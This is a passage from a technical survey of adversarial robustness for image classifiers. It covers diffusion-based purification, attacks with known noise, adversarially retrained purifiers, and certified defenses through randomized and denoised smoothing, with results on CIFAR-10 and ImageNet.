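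The model works less well for the purifier. An attack with a similarity of 0.17 should succeed only on images that the ideal attack could get misclassified with 17% of its budget. Yet an attack using averaged gradients lowered accuracy from 86% to 59%, which would mean that nearly a third of the correctly classified images were that fragile. Yuezhang and Wei found that real attacks do more damage than random perturbations with the same similarity to the ideal direction. They attribute this to curved decision boundaries, which the model leaves out.

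### Does robustness from randomness count?

An attacker who knows the noise has more information than the usual white-box attacker. Liu and colleagues argue that this can be realistic, because computers generate pseudorandom numbers from a seed that the attacker might learn. But a defender can easily use an unpredictable generator, so for most systems known noise is more useful as a diagnostic tool than as a threat model. Testing with known noise measures how well the purifier neutralizes perturbations when the attacker doesn't have to guess the noise.

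The exception is a defense that deliberately reuses its noise, which Lucas and colleagues recommended to stop attackers from resubmitting an image until it succeeds. If the seed leaks, an attacker can do exactly what these experiments did. Even if the seed stays secret, the attacker can query a function that no longer changes between queries.

The two groups disagree about what the residual represents. Yuezhang and Wei call it gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. Liu and colleagues consider it real robustness. To support this, they tested an attacker who knew the defense would use one of 128 known sets of noise and who averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting perturbation raised the loss much less than one designed for a single known set, which suggests that no perturbation works well against all the sets. However, the attack took only one gradient step on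 each of 128 images, and a longer attack might have found a perturbation that works better across the sets.

Liu and colleagues have the stronger case when the attacker gets one attempt. Gradient masking normally means that a better attack exists but is hard to find. Here the better attack depends on random numbers that the attacker cannot know. This protection weakens when the attacker can resubmit the image. Liu and colleagues tried to increase it by adding another source of randomness to DiffPure's denoising, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

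### Predicting robustness from the compression rate

The robustness that remains when the attacker knows the noise depends closely on how much the purifier shrinks small differences. Yuezhang and Wei measure this with the compression rate,

compression rate = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with fixed noise and η is a small random perturbation. A rate of 1 means that the perturbation keeps its full length, and lower rates mean stronger shrinkage. Computing it requires only running the purifier on pairs of images, without any gradients.

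Fifteen versions of the purifier were measured on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the compression rate, followed by robust accuracy with known noise.

| Noise level | Random denoising | Deterministic denoising | Random denoising without initial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.552; 0.1% | 0.641; 0.1% | 0.461; 0.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.420; 1.0% | 0.499; 0.4% | 0.355; 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.299; 8.6% | 0.364; 2.2% | 0.248; 18.5% |
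| 0.10 | 0.231; 23.7% | 0.281; 10.9% | 0.195; 34.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.201; 35.3% | 0.241; 15.6% | 0.177; 43.0% |

Across all 15, robust accuracy almost always rises as the compression rate falls. It is low above a rate of about 0.3 and increases quickly around 0.2.

Similarity between the populations of purified and clean images is a much worse predictor of robust accuracy. Yuezhang and Wei measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained vision network extracts from two sets of images. For the purifier without initial noise, raising the noise level from 0.02 to 0.15 made the populations less similar, increasing FID from 0.150 to 0.201, but robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. This is evidence against the idea that purification works by making the two populations more alike, which Nie and colleagues' convergence theorem suggested.

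The compression rate can also predict robustness. If a purifier shrinks every perturbation to 23% of its length, an attack with a budget of 8/255 should affect the classifier about as much as an attack of 1.8/255 without a purifier. Yuezhang and Wei purified each clean image and measured the smallest perturbation of the result that fools the unprotected classifier. They predicted robustness as the share of images for which this perturbation exceeds the reduced budget. At a noise level of 0.1, the predicted and measured values were 26.0% and 23.7% for random denoising, 10.6% and 10.9% for deterministic denoising, and 40.9% and 34.9% without initial noise.

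On ImageNet, the same method predicts 42.2% accuracy for random denoising. But the BPDA attack with known noise had already reduced accuracy to 29.5% for what appears to be the same purifier, so the prediction is at least 12 points too high.

This is likely because the compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker looks for those that shrink least. Yuezhang and Wei's analysis of the score fits the pattern described earlier for smooth changes, in which denoising shrinks differences quickly in directions where real images hardly vary and slowly in directions where they vary a lot.

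By one estimate, ImageNet pictures vary in only about 45 independent directions, though each has many thousands of pixel values. A random perturbation therefore lies almost entirely in directions where it shrinks quickly. An attacker can concentrate the perturbation in the other directions, as the low-frequency attack does.

### Retraining the purifier on attacks

Two groups retrained the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations along with Gaussian noise, while leaving the classifier unchanged.

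Liu and colleagues call their method adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT). For each training image, it first looks for a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel the denoised result, using five gradient updates. It then sorts the values of this perturbation and replaces them, in order, with the sorted values of a random Gaussian sample. The result keeps the attack's pattern but has the distribution of ordinary noise. ADDT mixes this pattern into the training noise,

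training noise = √(1 − λ²) · Gaussian noise + λ · adversarial pattern

with λ at most 0.3, and trains the model to recover the clean image. Retraining on ordinary noise for comparison brought no improvement in robustness, so the gain does come from the adversarial patterns.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the model on a path from a noised attacked image to the clean one. The perturbation is present in full at the start and fades to zero by the end. They found training perturbations with three PGD updates through the purifier and the classifier, keeping the noise level and the random noise fixed throughout. Fixing both made the training attacks more effective for the same reason that known noise helps an attacker. Average robust accuracy over three types of attack was 53.5% for the full method, 50.2% without fixed noise, and 49.1% for DiffPure.

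Both groups tested their purifiers with 200 PGD updates, 20 runs per update and gradients through the whole purifier. The table shows robust accuracy for ℓ∞ attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

| Method | Dataset | Budget | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDT | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.93% | 55.76% |
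| ADDT | ImageNet | 4/255 | 35.31% | 35.83% |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| ADBM | SVHN | 8/255 | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| ADBM | ImageNet-100 | 4/255 | 22.2% | 25.2% |

The starting values on CIFAR-10 differ partly because Li and colleagues used only five deterministic denoising steps. Retraining added five to eight points on the small images but much less on larger ones. ADDT's half-point gain on ImageNet is well within the sampling error. ADDT also improved accuracy when the attacker knew the noise, so at least some of its gain comes from better purification. Its absolute accuracy may still be overstated, given Kassis and colleagues' results with better gradients.

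Neither method matches adversarial training against the attack that both approaches were trained on. The best adversarially trained classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison had 70.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 23 points more than ADBM. ADBM did better against attacks not used in training. Its robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1 was 63.3%, compared with 28.98% for the same classifier.

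Li and colleagues also prove that the purified image would match the clean one exactly if the training loss reached zero and the purifier denoised in a single step. But the loss cannot reach zero in practice, because even the best denoiser returns a blend of possible clean images.

### Realistic reconstructions

*Keep It Real* offers another explanation, based on purifiers that use image codecs instead of diffusion models. A codec such as JPEG stores a picture in fewer bits and reconstructs it with some loss of detail. Some neural codecs fill in the missing detail with plausible textures, so the result looks like a real photograph. The paper argues that this realism makes attacks harder. The codecs are deterministic, so randomness cannot explain their robustness.

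The best test uses CRDR, a codec whose realism is adjustable. With 400 PGD updates on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255, robust accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. At 16/255, it was close to zero at both settings, which suggests that the gradients were good enough for the attack to work. By contrast, Hyperprior, a less realistic codec, kept about 79% accuracy under the same attack at 4/255. Replacing Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers made no difference, so they had been useless to the attacker. When the attack used gradients from a network trained to imitate the codec, Hyperprior's accuracy fell to 0.98%.

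Part of CRDR's improvement comes from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 46.14% at the low realism setting to 62.02% at the high one because the classifier is more accurate on realistic images. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, about 17% were still classified correctly under attack at low realism and 31% at high realism. Realism still made a difference, but a smaller one than in the raw figures.

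The realism hypothesis also fits poorly with Yuezhang and Wei's results. *Keep It Real* defines realism as a match between the distributions of reconstructed and natural images, and describes FID as the usual way to estimate it. In Yuezhang and Wei's results, diffusion purifiers with better FID were not reliably more robust. Realism may mainly keep the classifier accurate on purified images, while shrinkage may protect it from the perturbation. Measuring CRDR's compression rate at both settings would test this, because the two explanations lead to different predictions if the rate stays the same.

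Realism did not help classifiers that were already robust. In the paper's experiments, preprocessing inputs with CRDR at high quality and high realism lowered the accuracy of all 11 leading RobustBench models tested.

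## Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Attacks on a purifier give only upper bounds on its robustness. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound. It turns any classifier into one whose predicted label provably cannot change within a computed ℓ2 distance of the input.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The construction starts from a base classifier f, which can be any function that takes an image and returns a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the image:

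g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value and every image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change g's label. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to x + δ for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is less than

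R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The formula for the certified radius uses Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 90% and p_B = 5%, the radius is about 0.37. If the runner-up class has all of the remaining 10%, the radius is 0.32.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

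Noisy copies of an image x form a cloud centered on x. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the center to x + δ, but the old and new clouds overlap. If the classifier assigns one label to most of the old cloud, it must therefore assign that label to a substantial part of the new one.

To find out how much it can lose, let A be the set of noisy images that f gives the winning label. The proof assumes only that A contains at least a share p_A of the old cloud. The worst possible A consists of the points that become least likely after the shift. For two Gaussians of equal width, the new density at a point z divided by the old one is

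exp( δ·z / σ² + constant )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it is smallest for the points farthest in the opposite direction. The worst A is therefore the half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, makes this argument exact.

The shift reduces the half-space's probability from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

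By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). The two bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R, so the original label still wins for any shorter perturbation. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 90%, a perturbation of length 0.25 leaves the original label with a probability of at least 61%.

The ratio ‖δ‖/σ is the length of the perturbation in standard deviations of the noise. It also determines how well an observer can detect a perturbation under DiffPure's noise. Smoothing can work even if the perturbation remains partly detectable, as long as the noise distributions around the clean and perturbed inputs overlap enough that the most probable label stays the same.

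Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its label. Earlier proofs for the same construction certified smaller radii.

A particular network can still be more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they changed its label on 17% of the certified images using perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% using perturbations of up to twice the radius. In an extreme case, f gives the losing label only inside a narrow band that covers just under half the cloud when x is at the band's center. Moving x never increases the share of the cloud inside the band, so the winning label can't change, yet the certified radius is close to zero.

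### Prediction and certification

Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so both procedures estimate them by running the base classifier on random noisy copies of the input.

Prediction returns only a label. It classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common labels. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. Setting the error rate to 0.001 keeps the chance of returning a label other than g's to at most 0.1%. If 100 votes are divided between two labels, the winner then needs at least 67.

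Certification also returns a radius and takes many more samples:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and pick the most common label.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that label appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

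The formula in step 4 follows from the theorem if we assume that the runner-up class has all the remaining probability. This assumption can only make the radius smaller, and Cohen and colleagues found that a single runner-up usually had most of the remaining probability.

Steps 1 and 2 need separate samples because a label picked for its high count in one sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample. A wrong guess in step 1 doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The wrong label will usually get less than half the votes in step 2, and the procedure will abstain.

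The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. It is the smallest value of p_A that would have at least a 0.1% chance of producing the observed count or a higher one.

Certification takes much longer than prediction. On one consumer GPU, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to predict an ImageNet label and 110 seconds to certify one. They certified only 500 images. At 110 seconds each, certifying 50,000 would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, as Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE*.

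With 100 noisy copies of each image, the smoothed classifier was correct on 65% of ImageNet images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. Most of the additional answers were wrong, so predicting with 100 copies instead of 10,000 loses little accuracy.

The 0.1% error rate applies to each certificate separately, so a few images in a large test set may have radii that are too large. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images into a guarantee of about 48% for those images, with 99.9% confidence.

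### How samples and noise cap the radius

Even a perfect base classifier gets a limited radius, because a finite number of samples can never prove that p_A is 100%. If the true probability is p, then n samples all agree with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to the error rate of 0.001 gives the highest lower bound that certification can return, and so the largest radius:

largest radius = σ · Φ⁻¹( 0.001^(1/n) )

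With 100,000 samples, the lower bound is 99.993%, or 3.81 standard deviations, so the radius at σ = 0.25 is at most 0.95. With 10,000 samples, the lower bound is 99.93%, or 3.20 standard deviations, and the radius is at most 0.80.

The next table gives the certified radius for other vote shares, calculated for σ = 0.25 and an error rate of 0.001.

| Share of samples with the winning label | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
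|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Additional samples help most when the vote is nearly unanimous. When it is divided, the radius is small however many samples there are.

The cap grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 samples per image. The table shows certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. At radius 0, this is the accuracy without an attack.

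| σ | Cap on the radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Certified accuracy drops to zero once the radius exceeds the cap. At σ = 0.25, for instance, a quarter of the images have a radius of at least 0.75, but none can reach 1.0.

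On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

Larger images can be classified correctly with more noise. If an image is twice as wide and twice as high, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the radius with the same accuracy. But a perturbation that changes every value by a fixed amount also has twice the ℓ2 norm, so the larger radius gives no additional protection against it.

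### Choosing the noise for each image

The best σ varies a lot from image to image, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Simply choosing σ separately for each input would break the proof, because a perturbation could change the choice. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, note that several earlier methods of this kind turned out not to give valid certificates.

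Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier, which picks σ and has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the total error rate is the sum of the two error rates. This takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

Jeong and Shin use several fixed noise levels, starting with the largest σ and moving to a smaller one if the vote is not decisive enough. The certificate must also rule out perturbations that would make one of the noisier classifiers confidently return a different label.

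### Using fewer samples

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with minimal loss. The radii calculated above only partly support this. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 shortens the radius by about an eighth when 90% of the votes agree, but by about a third when all of them do. The loss therefore depends on how many images have nearly unanimous votes.

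Park and colleagues avoid sampling in everyday use by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. They measure how much the surrogate overestimates the winning share on a separate set of images, then subtract a safety margin from its later predictions. The resulting certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved with ordinary sampling.

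This guarantee is weaker, however. The safety margin is reliable for images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, but an attacker's images come from a different one. The certificate also covers the smoothed classifier's label, while the system returns the surrogate's label. The two labels agree with high probability on an unaltered image, but the surrogate is an ordinary network, and the proof does not rule out a perturbation that fools it directly.

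### Putting a denoiser in front

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier recognizes noisy images, and ordinary classifiers do not. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius it can certify. The noisy copies look very different from the training images, so the classifier's votes are split among classes and p_A is low. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training their base classifiers on noisy images.

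Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser D in front of it. The smoothed classifier then becomes

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(D(x + noise)) = c )

The denoiser and classifier together form the new base classifier. The theorem still applies because its proof uses only the probability of each label under Gaussian noise, so the base classifier can itself be randomized. A poor denoiser leads to small radii or abstentions, but not to false certificates.

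Salman and colleagues' denoiser has a much easier task than purifiers such as PixelDefend and DiffPure, because it has to remove only Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chose. The purifiers have to remove a perturbation that an attacker designed to survive them. Obfuscated gradients also cannot inflate the certified result, since certification uses no gradients.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two objectives. The first is the average squared error between the denoised and the clean image:

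average of ‖ D(x + noise) − x ‖²

This needs neither labels nor access to the classifier. But an image can be close to the original in this sense and still lack the details the classifier relies on. The second objective, which they call stability, therefore penalizes changes in the classifier's output:

average of cross-entropy( F(D(x + noise)), f(x) )

Here F is the classifier's label probabilities for the denoised image, and f(x) is its label for the clean one. Training updates only the denoiser's weights, but it requires gradients through the classifier. When Salman and colleagues could only query the classifier, they trained the denoiser with gradients from other classifiers, and it also worked for the one they wanted to protect.

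On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, training the denoisers on stability alone worked best. On ImageNet that would have taken too much computation, so the denoisers were trained for squared error first and then fine-tuned for stability. The fine-tuned denoisers left strange artifacts in the images but gave better certificates than those trained on squared error alone.

### Results of the first denoisers

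The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 classifier. For each radius, Salman and colleagues report the best result across several noise levels.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 32% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| With denoiser, query access only | 48% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| With denoiser, full access | 50% | 33% | 14% | 6% |
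| Classifier trained on noisy images | 62% | 52% | 39% | 29% |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% without any change to the classifier. Full access to the classifier added only two points over query access. The classifier trained on noise was still 19 points ahead, and its lead grew at larger radii. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the denoiser with full access reached 41% at radius 0.5, compared with 45% for the classifier trained on noise. With query access, the denoiser reached only 20%.

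Salman and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image and point out that more would improve all their results. The improvement would be small at radius 0.5, where an image at σ = 0.25 needs about 98.2% of the votes with 10,000 samples and about 97.9% with 100,000. The number of samples matters more at radius 1.0, which is above the 0.80 cap for σ = 0.25. Reaching radius 1.0 required more noise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 60% to 38%.

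Salman et al. (2020) also applied denoised smoothing to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowledge of the underlying models. For budget reasons, they used 100 test images and 100 noisy copies of each. Denoising gave better certificates than smoothing the services directly, but using 100 copies limits the certified radius to 0.38 at an error rate of 0.001.

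Salman and colleagues used DnCNN, a standard network for removing noise from photographs, as their ImageNet denoiser. They expected better denoisers to raise certified accuracy. Carlini and colleagues later replaced DnCNN with a pretrained diffusion model.

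## Diffusion models as the denoiser in a certified classifier

Denoised smoothing needs a network that removes Gaussian noise of a known strength, and diffusion models learn to do this in training. Carlini and colleagues combined a published diffusion model with a published image classifier, without training either further, and certified 71.1% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best previous result was 57% by any method and 41% by denoised smoothing, the latter from a 2021 attempt that probably suffered from weaker diffusion models.

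### Matching the noise

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image at full contrast, but a diffusion model expects an image whose contrast has dropped to √α_t and whose noise has a standard deviation of √(1−α_t). Multiplying the smoothed image by √α_t corrects the contrast. The noise then matches as well if

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The defender solves this equation for the step t once for each σ. Classifying one noisy copy then takes four operations:

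1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once at step t and compute its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

The defense repeats this for every noisy copy, then counts the labels and computes the radius as in any other denoised smoothing.

Certified radii usually refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, while diffusion models work on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide. A σ of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5 for the model, which gives α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The scaled image keeps √0.8, or 89%, of its contrast and has noise with a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45. On Ho and colleagues' schedule this is about step 145 of 1,000, close to the noise level DiffPure uses on ImageNet. By the same calculation, σ = 0.5 gives α_t = 0.5, and σ = 1.0 gives α_t = 0.2, at which the image keeps only 45%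 of its contrast. A radius computed on the model's scale has to be halved to convert it to the 0-to-1 scale.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary images correctly. They ran certification on 1,000 random test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each.

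| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues say their method beats all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but in their comparison one earlier noise-trained classifier is slightly ahead at 1.5 (39.8%) and 2.0 (30.4%), though within sampling error. At 3.0, that classifier leads 23.4% to 13.1%. They suspect that under very heavy noise the diffusion model fills in features of the wrong class. The number of samples probably matters too. With σ = 1.0 and 10,000 noisy copies, a radius of 3.0 requires at least 9,997 copies to get the same label, whereas with 100,000 copies about 99.9% would be enough.

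For CIFAR-10, they used a smaller diffusion model trained only on that dataset, and certified the whole test set with 100,000 copies per image. They compared a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs with a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The table gives the best certified accuracy across the three noise levels. The first row takes the best earlier method separately at each radius.

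| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifiers trained for smoothing | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Salman and colleagues' denoisers | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Diffusion model and Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Diffusion model and ViT | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Diffusion model and fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
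| Diffusion model and fine-tuned ViT | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The Wide-ResNet row is the fairest test of the denoiser because it involves no extra data. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is almost 15 points higher than that of the earlier denoisers, though some of the gain may come from a better classifier. Replacing the Wide-ResNet with the ViT adds another seven points. The 71.1% on ImageNet reflects a very strong classifier as well as a good denoiser, and there is no similar comparison to separate their effects.

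Fine-tuning means briefly training the classifier on images that have been noised and then denoised. It helped the Wide-ResNet more than the ViT, which already performed better on denoised images. With fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet matched or beat the unmodified ViT at every radius without any outside data. However, the fine-tuned classifier is no longer off-the-shelf.

### One denoising step or many

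DiffPure denoises in a hundred small steps, but Carlini and colleagues' method uses one. Repeated random steps produce sharper pictures, but at a noise level of σ = 1.0 some of the detail is not in the original. In Carlini and colleagues' examples, the single step gives a blurry version of the original object, while the full process gives a realistic photograph that can show a different object.

The noisy image contains all the information the denoiser has about the original. Each random step of the reverse diffusion process adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information. The full process also outputs a single plausible original, so it partly determines the class before the classifier runs.

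Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, compared one-step and repeated-step denoising on 250 ImageNet images, using the same type of classifier and much heavier noise. The most common label was correct about equally often, with accuracies of 69.6% for one step and 68.4% for repeated steps at σ = 1.0, and 55.2% and 58.0% at σ = 1.5. When the correct label also needed a provable majority of the votes, one step did better at σ = 1.0, with 62.0% against 57.6%. The extra randomness of repeated steps therefore seems to spread the votes across labels more than it changes which label gets the most.

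A deterministic process with many steps avoids the fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues tried one on CIFAR-10 that takes 18 steps and runs the network 35 times. The table shows the unmodified classifiers' accuracy on the denoised images.

| σ | Wide-ResNet, one step | Wide-ResNet, 18 steps | ViT, one step | ViT, 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.50 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
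| 1.00 | 35.8% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

Deterministic steps cannot add information about the original image either. They must help by presenting that information in a form the classifier handles better, probably because the images are sharper. This would explain why the Wide-ResNet gains 18 points at σ = 1.0 and the ViT gains only three.

Deterministic denoising greatly reduced DiffPure's measured robustness, but it does not weaken the certificate in denoised smoothing. That certificate depends on the noise added to the input, so randomness in the denoiser would not strengthen it. Certification is slow, however. With a single denoising step, one GPU can denoise and classify 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 noisy copies of one image take about two minutes and the full test set takes two weeks. Running the diffusion model 35 times per copy would take far longer.

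### Training on many noise levels

If the diffusion model performs only one denoising step, a network trained for that noise level alone should do just as well. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. The table shows the ViT's accuracy on images denoised in one step.

| Noise used in training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
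|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| All levels from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range of a standard diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The specialists lost at their own noise level by 6 to 12 points. The reason isn't clear from the experiment, but plausibly heavy noise forces a network to learn the overall shapes of objects, light noise forces it to learn textures, and both help at the levels between. Salman and colleagues had trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, so the specialists' disadvantage accounts for some of the improvement over their results. A single diffusion model can also serve every σ, so combining several noise levels doesn't require training more denoisers.

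### Voting over several reconstructions

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to the full random process and runs it several times for each noisy copy. The majority label among the reconstructions counts as that copy's single vote.

Their justification starts from Bayes' rule. If the diffusion model were perfect, the process would turn an input z into a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

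p(x) · exp( −‖x − z‖² / 2σ² )

where p(x) is the density of natural images. The process therefore returns plausible originals in proportion to how likely they are, and the most common label among them is the most likely class. A single denoising step instead returns the average of these originals, which may look like none of them.

The vote can enlarge a certificate considerably. For example, if σ = 0.5 and a single reconstruction of any noisy copy gets the right label 70% of the time, then p_A without voting is 70% and the certified radius is 0.26. A vote among five reconstructions is right 84% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.49. But voting makes errors more likely on noisy copies whose reconstructions usually get the wrong label.

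Xiao and colleagues also describe the region of inputs from which an ideal purifier would recover the right label. They treat the purifier as returning the single most probable original. It then prefers an image x to a rival x′ if

(z − x) · (x′ − x) < σ² · log( p(x) / p(x′) ) + ½ ‖x′ − x‖²

If the two images are equally probable, the boundary lies halfway between them. Otherwise, more noise moves the boundary toward the less probable image, so heavy noise can leave rarer images on the same side as a common kind of picture nearby. Nobody can compute the probability p(x) of a real photograph, so the certificates still come from randomized smoothing.

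Xiao and colleagues report that DensePure reaches a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 67.0% at radius 1.0 and 42.2% at radius 2.0, about 13 points above the single-step method at both. They found an improvement at every radius on ImageNet, averaging seven points, but only comparable results on CIFAR-10. Shpilevskiy and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they reran DensePure with five votes. The share of images with a correct, provable majority was 61.6% at σ = 1.0, against 62.0% for the single step, and 45.6% against 38.4% at σ = 1.5. They didn't report accuracy at larger radii, so their figures don't directly contradict the original ones.

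### Adding noise again after denoising

Voting over reconstructions uses a lot of computation for denoising, the slowest part of the system. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that for 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image, denoising in a single step took 553 seconds and classification with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds.

DiffSmooth therefore repeats only the classification. It denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a little fresh noise to each, and averages the classifier's confidence over these versions to get the copy's vote. Based on the timings above, classifying five versions of each copy would lengthen certification by only about 8%.

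This design uses a classifier trained on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues found that putting a diffusion model in front of such a classifier didn't help much on its own. This makes sense, since the denoiser removes the kind of noise the classifier was trained on. The second round of noise puts it back at a lower level, where the classifier is both accurate and stable.

DiffSmooth reached 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best baseline in the paper. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, it reached 43.6%, compared with 39.4%.

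### Choosing the noise level for each image

Jeong and Shin's method falls back on a smaller σ when no label gets a clear majority. They distinguish two ways the heavily smoothed classifier can be wrong. It may have no clear majority because the noise has hidden the object, in which case a smaller σ can correct the prediction. It may also predict the wrong label with high confidence, for instance because the diffusion model associates a certain background with a certain object.

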